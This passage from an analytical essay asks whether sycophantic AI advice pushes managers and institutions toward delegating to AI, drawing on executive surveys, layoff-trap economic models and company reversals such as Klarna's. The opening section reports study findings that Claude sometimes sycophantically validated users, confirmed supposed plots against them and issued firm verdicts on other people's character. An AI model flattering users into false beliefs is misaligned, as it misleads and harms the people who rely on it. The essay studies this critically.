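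Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Typically, a user sought confirmation of a suspicion, received it and built on it. In severe cases, Claude described supposed plots against the user with words such as "CONFIRMED".

Users handed over value judgments differently, by asking whether they had been wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or whether to end a relationship. Claude often gave a firm verdict on someone's character or told the user what to do, and users rarely objected. Some of these verdicts flattered the user, but many addressed questions on which the user had no settled opinion. When people handed over actions, Claude commonly wrote complete messages that they appeared to send unchanged. This is more like the trial in which analysts adopted the coding agent's preferences than like an adviser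 echoing a sceptic.

The study shows that Claude sometimes validates users and that users sometimes hand their judgment over to it, but not that one leads to the other. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether users who received agreement in one conversation brought more decisions to Claude afterwards. Deference is also not always harmful. They point out that patients reasonably defer to doctors, and a person who asks for a second opinion on a moral question may form a better-considered view of their own.

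In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When the transcript showed that harm had occurred, ratings were well below average if users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that were not their own, because users often expressed regret in these conversations. Ratings remained above average if users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still held it.

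A developer that trained directly on such ratings could reward an AI for letting users hand over their judgment, as OpenAI may have rewarded sycophancy by using thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed how often such replies appeared. Training that also values honesty and harmlessness may therefore remove much of the pressure from users' approval, without discouraging these replies.

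In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or a different set of users may have started leaving ratings.

### From a trusted chatbot to an institution's decision

Sharma and colleagues suggest how personal reliance on AI could contribute to gradual disempowerment. People working with AI assistants may outperform people working alone. If AI-assisted work reflects people's values less than their unassisted work would, important parts of the economy could drift away from what people want while people still appear to be in charge. Their data on individual conversations cannot test this hypothesis.

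This is hard to apply to a purely sycophantic adviser. If the assistant only repeats the hospital director's opinions, she can consult it every hour without handing over much judgment, because the opinions are still hers. The assistant gains influence on questions where she has no opinion, or where it selects which facts she sees. Its agreement about triage would matter if it led her to bring such questions to the assistant and accept its answers.

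The earlier algebra shows how much this might add to formal delegation. Greater trust raises w, the weight that principals give the advice, which multiplies any existing tilt but cannot create one. Suppose the director has no view on automating the billing office and the assistant leans toward it by 0.2. With a weight of 0.5, she moves by 0.1. If agreement about triage had raised that weight by 8 per cent, to 0.54, she would move by 0.108. An increase this small would matter only if she asked about many such decisions or if her trust kept growing.

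The adviser's lean toward AI also limits how much trust it can earn from sceptics. In the earlier example, a lean of 0.2 cancelled the adviser's deference to mild opponents, so it could not win them over by agreeing with them. Enthusiasts still receive strong agreement. For the third possibility to work on a sceptic, the adviser has to side with them on one question and lean toward AI on others. This is plausible for a director who opposes AI triage but has never thought about using AI for billing.

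Institutions add further obstacles. The chatbot the director trusts is usually a different product from the system that would take over the work, and she could value the chatbot but doubt the system. The hospital's board and lawyers may also have to approve the purchase, and perhaps staff must agree to it, but none of them have to share her trust. Most of the evidence on trust concerns quarrels and personal habits, where people can mostly decide for themselves.

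But informal reliance doesn't need anyone's approval. The director can ask an assistant about staffing, complaints and the budget without the board vote that a triage system requires. If she usually follows its advice, the hospital has delegated part of those decisions without recording it. A survey of which AI systems hospitals have bought would miss this.

To find out whether managers' personal trust in AI affects how much their organisations delegate to it, researchers would have to study managers who oppose a particular use of AI. They would need to know whether these managers trust an assistant more after it agrees with them, and whether they then ask it about matters they used to settle with colleagues. Trust ratings would not be enough, so researchers would also have to measure over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice.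 They could do this by including some advice they know to be wrong. They would also have to follow the managers' organisations long enough to see whether the approved uses of AI increased.

New versions of a model could provide some of this evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, with improvements in other areas too. If agreement drives reliance, people who switched to the newer model should have brought it fewer decisions than they brought to the old one. But a more capable model also attracts more use, which could hide the effect. A company could avoid this problem by giving all its managers the same model and varying only whether it is instructed to take their side.

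## Whether those who decide are the enthusiasts

Sycophantic advice with no bias of its own would still favour delegation to AI if the people who decide whether to delegate already wanted to. This was the first reply to the objection that agreement has no direction, but surveys only partly support it. Executives expect more from AI than their employees do, but most expect it to change little at their own firms. Many people who are hopeful about AI don't want to delegate their own decisions to it.

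### What executives expect

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, including the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They ran the survey through central banks in three of the countries and a university in Australia. In the US and Britain, recruiters phoned potential participants to confirm their positions, and nobody was paid. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

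AI was in use at 69 per cent of the firms, but about nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. For the next three years, about 37 per cent expected AI to raise productivity, measured as sales per employee, and 26 per cent expected it to reduce the number of employees. But 60 per cent expected no effect on productivity, and 63 per cent expected none on employment.

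The researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 employees in the US, who did not necessarily work for the same firms.

| Over the next three years | US executives | US employees |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on productivity | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Expected effect of AI on employment | −1.2% | +0.5% |
| Current AI use per week | 1.7 hours | 1.8 hours |

The averages for executives are rough because executives chose from five options, and the researchers counted any effect above 5 per cent as 7.5 per cent. A firm that expects to lose a third of its staff therefore counts the same as one that expects to lose 6 per cent. The hours reported by executives and employees are also not strictly comparable, because executives picked a range of hours for all kinds of AI, while employees reported the time they had spent on generative AI the week before.

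*CEOs are mandating that employees use AI. They're hardly using it themselves* (Zillman, 2026) describes a talk in which Bloom offered two explanations for the gap between executives and employees. Either executives have "drunk the Kool Aid" and employees are realistic, or employees don't see the full picture. Bloom finds the second more convincing, and described an executive who heard staff discussing how AI could make their work more efficient and wondered whether to get rid of them. If executives are too optimistic, an honest AI adviser could correct them, but if they know something their staff don't, there would be less to correct.

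We can put these answers into the earlier algebra by treating executives who expect job losses as supporters of automation, which is generous, since people can expect job losses without wanting them. The 26 per cent who expect fewer jobs get a stance of +0.5, the roughly 11 per cent who expect more jobs get −0.5, and everyone else gets zero, so the average stance is 0.075. If the adviser has no lean, and sycophancy and the weight on advice are both 0.5, advice raises that average by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.075, or about 0.02. With the same weight on advice, an adviser with a lean of 0.2 and no sycophancy would raise it by 0.1. The adviser's lean matters more because most of these executives have a stance of zero, which sycophancy cannot amplify.

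### Leaders who buy AI and boards that want it faster

Accenture found more commitment to AI among the 3,000 executives it surveyed in July and August 2026. Of these, 75 per cent planned to increase AI investment over the next year, and 49 per cent said they would keep increasing it even if an AI bubble burst. Accenture sells AI services, so it benefits if companies believe their rivals are investing.

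These leaders had nevertheless become less optimistic about their businesses. The share who expected to hire more people over the next year fell from 74 per cent in January to 61 per cent, and the share who expected their domestic revenue to grow fell from 90 to 71 per cent. Only 15 per cent were redesigning whole processes around AI and 20 per cent were deploying AI agents across departments, so a company can evidently spend more on AI without handing it much of the work.

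Accenture's results also don't suggest that enthusiastic leaders are imposing AI on reluctant staff. In a parallel survey of 3,000 employees at organisations of the same size, 43 per cent used AI daily, compared with 41 per cent of the leaders. More than half of the employees would trust an AI agent to complete tasks from start to finish, and 64 per cent said they try AI tools before asking a colleague for help.

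Boards may be keener on AI than chief executives are. BCG's *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026) covers 351 chief executives and 274 board members. BCG is also a consultancy that offers to help companies transform themselves, so a finding that leaders disagree about AI suits its business. About 60 per cent of the chief executives thought their boards were rushing AI, and more than a third thought their boards overestimated how far it can replace people. Directors who were less confident in their knowledge of AI were more likely to think their organisation was moving too slowly, which BCG attributes to a fear of missing out.

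A sycophantic assistant could make this disagreement worse by telling a director that the company is falling behind and telling the chief executive that the board has believed the hype. But directors who know little about AI also have the most to learn from a chatbot, even an agreeable one. In the experiment with 30 decisions, people who had more to learn seemed to become more moderate, so advice could make the keenest directors less enthusiastic.

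Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82 per cent of 104 directors of US public companies had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months, up from 66 per cent in September 2025. According to Deloitte, boards that use AI mostly use it to read and summarise reports and prepare questions. AI may therefore influence directors through a summary of the chief executive's automation plan rather than through an answer to "should we automate?".

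A survey by a business school, which has less to sell, found boards fairly detached. IESE Insight's *More than half of boards of directors have yet to see significant business value* reports responses from chief executives and directors at 130 companies in 24 countries. Of them, 55 per cent thought AI was not yet producing significant results. Only 15 per cent of boards discussed AI-related challenges at every meeting, and 36 per cent did so once a year. Boards that did focus on AI more often wanted it to cut costs (52 per cent) than to create new business (30 per cent). Accenture's executives emphasised growth instead, and 76 per cent of them thought AI helped revenue more than it reduced costs. Cutting costs is closer to replacing workers than pursuing growth is.

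### Politicians and the public

Elected officials hold mixed views. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,028 local officials in 2022 and 2023. Most expected AI to harm jobs and increase inequality, and most supported government oversight. They also felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and thought they were unlikely to have to in the next few years. The survey is now old, and many of the officials will since have had to decide whether to buy AI tools.

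Interest has grown. KTNV's *Local governments expand AI use while navigating transparency concerns* reports that 96 per cent of mayors were interested in using generative AI, and quotes a National League of Cities official who recalls early enthusiasm, "particularly from elected officials". Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes an anonymous poll of Ohio legislators. Most of the 40 who replied used AI in their work and believed it made them more efficient, though legislators who use AI may have been more willing to reply.

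However, a mayor can be interested in a tool without committing to much. CivicPulse, a research organisation, surveyed 1,399 local officials in late 2025 for Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Polarization in America*. Most officials saw value in simple tools for keeping residents informed, such as online calendars (80 per cent) and recordings of meetings (75 per cent), but officials agreed less about AI.

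The American public is more pessimistic. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42 per cent expected a negative one. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI, cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 70 per cent thought AI would reduce job opportunities. Yet employees in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to add jobs at their own employer. People may see AI as a threat to other people's jobs, or expect their own firm to be one of the winners. Either way, someone's general pessimism about AI is a poor guide to how they would answer a question about their own workplace.

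### Three attitudes that surveys confuse

Someone can be optimistic about AI, willing to let it make decisions for them, or willing to let it do other people's work. They can hold any one of these attitudes without the others, and only the last two are about delegation.

Many US federal judges are optimistic about AI, but few say they delegate decisions to it. Researchers at Northwestern University contacted 502 randomly chosen judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. According to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), about 43 per cent were optimistic about AI's potential for the courts and 42 per cent were concerned. More than 60 per cent had used an AI tool in their judicial work, mostly for legal research. But only 1.8 per cent, about two judges, said they used it to make decisions, and 4.5 per cent said they used it to inform them. Some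 judges may have under-reported their use out of embarrassment.

Groups of judges that were more optimistic about AI did not even use it more. Half of the bankruptcy judges were concerned about AI and 40 per cent were optimistic, yet they used it most, 32 per cent of them at least weekly. Magistrate judges were more often optimistic than concerned, but 22 per cent used it at least weekly. These groups are small, so the ranking could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that optimistic people are heavy users. One judge used AI every day outside work but never for a case.

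Executives' attitudes are harder to judge because questions about their firms mix the last two attitudes. A chief executive who plans to automate the claims department is delegating other people's work. The same person might not let software choose the next acquisition, and the surveys of investment plans don't cover that. Executives' own use of AI suggests that the two attitudes differ somewhat. In the international survey, 28 per cent did not use AI at all in a typical week and another 41 per cent used it for an hour at most. Zillman reports that bosses meanwhile encourage their staff to use it by paying bonuses, tracking usage and counting enthusiasm for AI in performance reviews.

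However, executives' low use of AI is weak evidence that they are unwilling to delegate to it. They may spend most of their day in meetings, where a chatbot is little help, and employees use AI for about as long as they do. Their low use also does not show hypocrisy, since a hospital director can reasonably buy a scanner she will never operate.

The public makes a similar distinction about politicians. In *Democracy by Algorithm*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara asked 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. In both countries, support was higher for AI that helps members of parliament than for AI that decides in their place, and the British were especially opposed to AI making the decisions. People also dislike it when others delegate authority over them to AI. Public Citizen reports that 80 per cent of Americans would be unwilling to take a job with an AI program as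 their direct supervisor.

The reply about enthusiasts depends on the principal's stance on the particular question they ask. A sycophantic adviser would agree with an executive that invoices should be automated and that the executive's own judgment is irreplaceable. The company could then automate more of its lower-level work and none of the work at the top, even if that executive were more optimistic about AI than anyone else there.

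### Why people distrust algorithms

Two older studies of people, which Bo and colleagues adapted for language models, suggest why people are reluctant to rely on algorithms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm forecast, and so seen it make mistakes, became less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. Noah Castelo and colleagues reported in 2019 that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, and that describing a task in more objective terms raises their trust.

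Both findings may help explain why attitudes differ between those who decide and those who do the work. Staff who process claims see the software's errors one at a time, while the executive who bought it sees a monthly report. One of the federal judges recalled that a law clerk had AI write a memo on a question she had just researched, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. That story gives a judge a more vivid reason for caution than an average accuracy rate would. Executives may also see their own work as a matter of judgment and other people's as routine, which would make them more willing to automate other people's work. Neither experiment tested executives in this way, so these are only hypotheses.

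The experiments also tested older technology, with participants judging statistical forecasts and simple recommendations rather than a system that can explain itself and apologise. Accenture's survey found employees who would trust an agent with a whole task, which suggests that this distrust has weakened, at least at large companies.

People who are reluctant to use AI can also hold authority. Judges have wide discretion over how their chambers work, and LawNext reports that 20 per cent formally prohibited their staff from using AI, another 18 per cent discouraged it, and about a third permitted or encouraged it. A regulator who must approve a medical device, a senior doctor whose department would use it, or a union with a say over staffing may also be able to stop a plan. If they consulted a sycophantic assistant, it would probably help them argue against the plan.

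### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

In an experiment that José Parra-Moyano and colleagues described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, executives forecast the share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Some then discussed it with their peers, others consulted ChatGPT, and both groups forecast again. Those who had used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the executives who had talked to each other.

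Flattery may have increased the executives' enthusiasm, but agreement alone would have raised the average forecast only if most of them already expected a rise. That is plausible for a company whose shares had climbed for years. To tell whether the AI was agreeing with them, we would need to compare how the optimists and the pessimists each changed their forecasts.

ChatGPT's own forecasts could have had the same effect. In *Extrapolation and Miscalibration in LLM Stock Return Forecasts*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in share returns will continue. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. An executive who adopted such a forecast would become more hopeful and more certain without any flattery. However, the forecasts were more pessimistic when Chen and colleagues gave the models prices instead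 of returns, so the direction of this bias may depend on what the executives typed.

Nvidia was also an awkward choice for this purpose. Models overestimate salaries in AI jobs, and a similar bias could lead them to overestimate the prospects of a company that sells AI chips. Repeating the experiment with a falling share in an unrelated industry would help distinguish a bias toward AI from a tendency to follow trends.

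Part of the difference may be due to the peers, because executives who hear one another's forecasts learn that others disagree and may become more cautious. The experiment is therefore better evidence of overconfidence than of sycophancy. It also suggests that a company can lose something useful when a chatbot replaces a conversation between colleagues. It did not test whether the executives became keener to delegate to AI, and a person can be wrong about Nvidia's shares and still prefer nurses to AI for triage.

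### Counting authority instead of heads

A balanced range of opinion among the public does not guarantee a balanced range among those who decide. If sᵢ is a person's stance and aᵢ is their share of the authority over a decision, with all the shares adding up to 1, the average that matters is

S = Σ aᵢ·sᵢ.

Suppose a hospital with 1,000 staff is considering AI triage. The stances and shares of authority here are invented.

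| Group | People | Stance | Authority if executives decide | Authority if a clinical committee decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 10 | +0.5 | 80% | 25% |
| Clinicians | 190 | −0.2 | 15% | 70% |
| Other staff | 800 | −0.1 | 5% | 5% |

The average stance is −0.11 if everyone counts equally. Weighted by authority, it is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.1 = +0.365 if the executives decide, and −0.02 if the committee does. If everyone then consults an adviser with no lean, with k and w both at 0.5, each stance becomes a quarter stronger. The weighted average rises to about +0.46 under the executives and falls to −0.025 under the committee. The same staff and the same advice therefore produce a tilt toward AI triage or a slight tilt against it, depending on who decides.

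If the advice instead moderated people's views, as an ordinary chatbot did in the 30 decisions, giving enthusiasts the authority would have the opposite effect. If the executives decide, reducing every stance by a fifth would lower the average from +0.365 to about +0.29.

Any average is misleading when one group holds a veto. Suppose the hospital can introduce AI triage only if both the executives and the clinicians have a stance above zero. The sycophantic adviser moves the executives from +0.5 to +0.625, which doesn't affect the outcome because they already agreed, and moves the clinicians from −0.2 to −0.25. The plan fails, as it would have without advice, but the executives now have to win over clinicians who are slightly more opposed. The executives might do better with a smaller system that doesn't need the clinicians' consent, such as one that only schedules appointments.

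## Whether competition rewards those who delegate

According to the argument from competition, agreeable advice can lead to more delegation even if it strengthens enthusiasm and reluctance equally. For this to be true, competition has to reward delegation, and amplifying those attitudes has to cause some change that competition would not have caused anyway.

### Why firms may automate more than suits them

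In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model an industry whose firms automate so much that they reduce their own profits. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps everything it saves in wages. The workers then have less to spend, which reduces sales, but other firms lose most of those sales.

The model has N identical firms selling the same product. Each starts with one worker per task and chooses a share α of its tasks to automate. If we measure everything in units of a worker's wage, an automated task costs c instead of 1, which saves v = 1 − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder to integrate, and f measures how fast that cost rises. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's product. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their wages through new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces spending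 on the product by

ℓ = λ(1 − η).

All the firms sell the same amount at the same price, so they share this loss equally. Compared with an industry in which nobody automates, a firm's profit per task changes by

v·α − ℓ·ᾱ − (f/2)·α²,

where α is the firm's own choice and ᾱ is the average over all N firms. By automating one more task, the firm saves v, pays fα to integrate it and loses only ℓ/N in sales. It does best to stop where these balance:

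α = (v − ℓ/N)/f.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop at (v − ℓ)/f. Deciding separately, they automate too much by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/f, as long as both levels lie between 0 and 1. The formula for a firm's own best level doesn't include its rivals' choices, so that level is best whatever they do.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the result with an example in which AI costs 30 per cent of a wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their pay, so v is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. When f is 1, the formulas give the following results.

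| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +6.1% of a wage | −24.5% |
| 2 | 52.5% | +4.6% of a wage | −36.8% |
| 7 | 65% | +1.6% of a wage | −45.5% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | −49% |

A single firm bears all the lost demand, so it stops automating at the level that is best for the industry. When there are very many firms, they automate twice as much, and the lost sales cancel out everything they gain.

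If integration costs nothing, firms automate either everything or nothing. Suppose there are two firms, AI saves 0.4 per task, and each automated task reduces spending by 0.6, a loss the firms share equally. A firm that automates alone gains 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and costs its rival 0.3. If both automate, each loses 0.2. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each is better off automating regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither did.

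An honest AI adviser wouldn't help these firms, because they already foresee the outcome. It could tell a chief executive that the industry is destroying its own demand and that the firm should automate anyway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for them, which resembles Greenblatt's proposal for personal representatives. Workers could win severance pay, and firms would then automate less. But much of the lost demand falls on rival firms, which take no part in the bargain. Of the six policies compared in the paper, only a tax on each automated task removes all the excess automation. With seven firms, the tax would be 30% of a wage.

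In the model, firms automate too much only if displaced workers lose income. If those workers moved to better-paid jobs, η would be above 1 and firms would automate too little. With η at 1.2, seven firms would automate 71 per cent of tasks when 80 per cent would be best for them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider an η above 1 unlikely, since workers who lost their jobs in the past have usually suffered lasting income losses. But firms automate heavily in both cases, because the model assumes that AI is cheaper than workers. The model can therefore show that firms automate too much, but not that delegating is profitable in the first place.

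The standard version also leaves out the kind of competition the reply relies on, because a firm that automates takes no sales from its rivals. An extension adds this by letting AI produce more per task than a worker does. Suppose AI produces 20 per cent more, and one of two firms automates half its tasks. That firm makes 1.1 units for each unit its rival makes, and takes 52 per cent of sales. Once the rival does the same, each firm returns to half of sales. Better AI therefore increases the excess, because firms automate more to win customers from one another and their gains cancel out.

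The model covers one industry in one period. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that covering one industry mostly makes the model understate the problem, since layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others. However, a λ of one half is far too high for any single industry. Bank clerks, for example, don't spend half their pay on banking. That value makes more sense for a large part of the economy. In a narrow industry, firms would lose few of their own customers by automating, and most of the harm would fall on firms in other industries. Because the model covers only one period, it also leaves out retraining, which would reduce the problem over time.

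The assumption that firms are identical matters most for sycophancy. Every firm in the model automates to the same extent, so there are no enthusiasts or sceptics whose views an adviser could amplify. There is also no evidence yet that the trap exists. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the trap's distinctive sign would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, but that AI has not yet displaced enough workers for this to appear.

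### Copying a rival's risks

People may also delegate because a rival has done so. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a similar choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of online participants played companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

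Winners who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. This risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds with a maximum of 60 per cent had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

People chose Unsafe about equally often with a maximum of 60 per cent and one of 90, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90. They had also preregistered a prediction that people's appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, would be related to how often they chose Unsafe, but it was not. People did choose Unsafe more often at 10 per cent, a version that the researchers added after seeing the first results.

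The rules may explain why a higher maximum made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright and earns about 110 points, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even when the maximum is 90 per cent. A little risk was therefore worth taking in every version.

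The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited. The rival's last move was the clearest predictor of a player's next choice. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had also chosen Safe. In the preregistered type of analysis, this association narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

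The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was significant only when the analysis also included the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. The findings about rivals and race position also came from exploratory analyses, which are more likely than preregistered ones to reflect chance.

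Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition itself made people take risks. Unsafe development also isn't the same as delegation to AI, and no participant had an adviser. Still, if managers copy their rivals in this way, their own stance on delegation matters less, and so does an AI adviser that strengthens it.

Agreeable advice might then matter most for who goes first. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's explanation of such cascades. At a party where nobody is dancing, one bold person starts, which brings in the next boldest, and so on until most people have joined. Advice that amplifies existing leanings would make more managers bold enough to start, but it would also make the reluctant ones slower to join. On balance this might favour delegation, because companies tend to announce that they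 have adopted AI, while a decision to leave things alone gives rivals little to copy.

The race also suggests that competition would reward caution when the risk is high and falls on whoever takes it. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which players tend to adopt strategies that earn more. When such imitation was strong and the maximum risk was 10 per cent, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60 per cent, the leading strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent it was to start with Safe and then copy. In this model, the player who took the risk also suffered the setback. Similarly, a bank loses money when its lending software makes expensive mistakes, but it may hardly notice when the software wrongly rejects good borrowers, because the borrowers suffer most of the harm.

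### What agreement adds if competition decides

If competition eventually forces every firm to delegate, sycophantic advice can't change the outcome, but it can change how quickly the industry gets there. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, describes how selection changes an average. Applied to firms' stances, it is

Δmean(s) = Cov(R, s) + mean(R·Δs),

where R is a firm's growth relative to the industry average and the means are weighted by firm size. The covariance is positive if firms that favour delegation grow faster. The other term covers firms that change their own stance, for instance because they took advice or copied a rival.

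Suppose a firm's growth R rises linearly with its stance s, so that R = 1 + r·(s − mean(s)), where r is the reward for favouring delegation. The covariance between growth and stance is then r times the variance of the stances. If the 60 mild supporters and 40 mild opponents from the earlier example run firms of equal size, the variance is 0.1536. With r at 0.5, competition shifts the average stance by 0.077 in one round. Agreeable advice that makes every stance a quarter stronger raises the variance to 0.24 and the shift to 0.12. The table also includes advice that weakens every stance by a fifth, roughly how much an ordinary chatbot narrowed differences in the 30 decisions. The table assumes that firms take advice once, before they start competing.

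| Advice | Stances | Variance | Shift in the first round | Rounds until supporters have over 95% of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.154 | 0.077 | 6 |
| Amplifies | +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.240 | 0.120 | 5 |
| Narrows | +0.32 and −0.32 | 0.098 | 0.049 | 8 |

Supporters take over the market in all three cases. Amplification brings this forward by one round, while advice that narrows differences delays it by two. A delay could matter if it gave workers time to retrain or a government time to pass a law. If delegating loses money, r is negative and opponents take over instead. Amplification then speeds up the move away from delegation, because the most enthusiastic firms lose the most. Competition therefore makes sycophancy favour or discourage delegation only if competition itself already does so.

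The calculation assumes that a manager's stance directly affects the firm's growth, but competition rewards or punishes what firms do. As in the earlier example, amplification changes nothing if the bar for delegating is at zero. If the bar is high, amplification creates the first delegators and so starts a process that would not have begun without it. If AI stays on by default, amplification creates the first firms that hold out, and competition can reveal whether they were right.

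The assumption that profit rises steadily with delegation is also unrealistic. In the layoff model, a firm's profit peaks at a particular level of automation, 65 per cent when there are seven firms. A firm that automates 40 or 90 per cent of its tasks earns less per task than it would at 65 per cent, by about 3 per cent of a wage. In an industry already near the most profitable level, amplification would push enthusiasts above it and sceptics below it. Both would earn less, and competition would do little to change the average level of automation.

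Competition may also have little effect for years. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity. A firm's growth also depends on prices, management and luck. If r were 0.05 rather than 0.5, the first round would shift the average stance by only 0.012 even with amplification, and a sceptical firm could survive for a long time.

### Companies that took work back

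Some companies have found that they delegated too much. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, shrank from about 5,527 employees in 2022 to about 2,907 by 2025. According to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*, Klarna stopped hiring and used AI in place of people who left. Its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, and average pay for the remaining employees rose by nearly 60 per cent.

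In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the cost-cutting had gone too far. According to Fortune (2025), he said relying on AI had led to "lower quality". The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) describes a plan to recruit staff so that customers could always speak to a person.

The new recruitment was for customer service, but Klarna had also automated much of its marketing and internal work. For the second quarter of 2026, Klarna (2026) reported revenue of $1.042 billion, up 27 per cent on a year earlier, and adjusted operating income of $91 million, up 214 per cent. These results could mean that the market rewards heavy automation but punishes firms that take it too far, or that Klarna grew for reasons unrelated to AI.

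Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a much smaller decision. In July 2025 it announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer service workers, about 2 per cent of its contact centre staff. Within weeks, it told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the decision had been an error. It apologised and let the workers keep their jobs. Their union said calls had been increasing and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union had also campaigned against the cuts, so we can't tell how much of the reversal was due to the bot's performance.

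The bank has since made far larger cuts. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports that another 172 technology workers would lose their jobs, bringing the year's total to more than 1,000 by the union's count. The cuts followed a record annual profit of $11 billion. The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles there. Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) reports that its rival National Australia Bank is cutting 2,500 staff.

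These cuts are poor evidence of how much the banks delegate to AI. Commonwealth Bank cited changing customer needs as well as technology, and the union accused it of advertising similar jobs in India, which the bank denied. The record profit does not look like the layoff trap either. But a few large banks dominate the Australian market, and the model predicts the least excess automation in markets with few firms.

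Surveys suggest that reversals are common. Tilo's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* covers a Careerminds poll of 600 human resources professionals whose organisations had made layoffs. Careerminds sells services for laid-off workers. Among organisations that had cut jobs because of AI, 33 per cent had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 36 per cent had refilled more than half. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names Ford as well as Klarna. Fortune also cites an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return.

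Rehiring doesn't always restore every lost job, though. A company that cuts 100 jobs and refills 60 still has 40 fewer people doing the work. The reports also tend to miss the mistake of automating too late, because a bank that loses money this way doesn't make the news, while one that automates too soon may have to apologise in public.

None of these companies went out of business because it had delegated too much. Their managers noticed a problem and changed course, so the reversals belong in the part of the Price equation that covers firms changing their own stance. A sycophantic assistant could delay such corrections, just as it could help a sceptic explain away a rival's success. A manager who is proud of a new voice bot might ask an assistant whether the bot is working and hear mostly about the calls it handled well. At Commonwealth Bank, though, any assistant would have struggled to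 hide the growing number of calls.

### When handovers are hard to undo

Commonwealth Bank could reverse its decision within weeks because it could offer the 45 workers their old jobs. Klarna had shrunk over about three years and its former workers had left, so it had to recruit. Lock-in occurs when going back becomes so costly that an organisation keeps an arrangement it would no longer choose.

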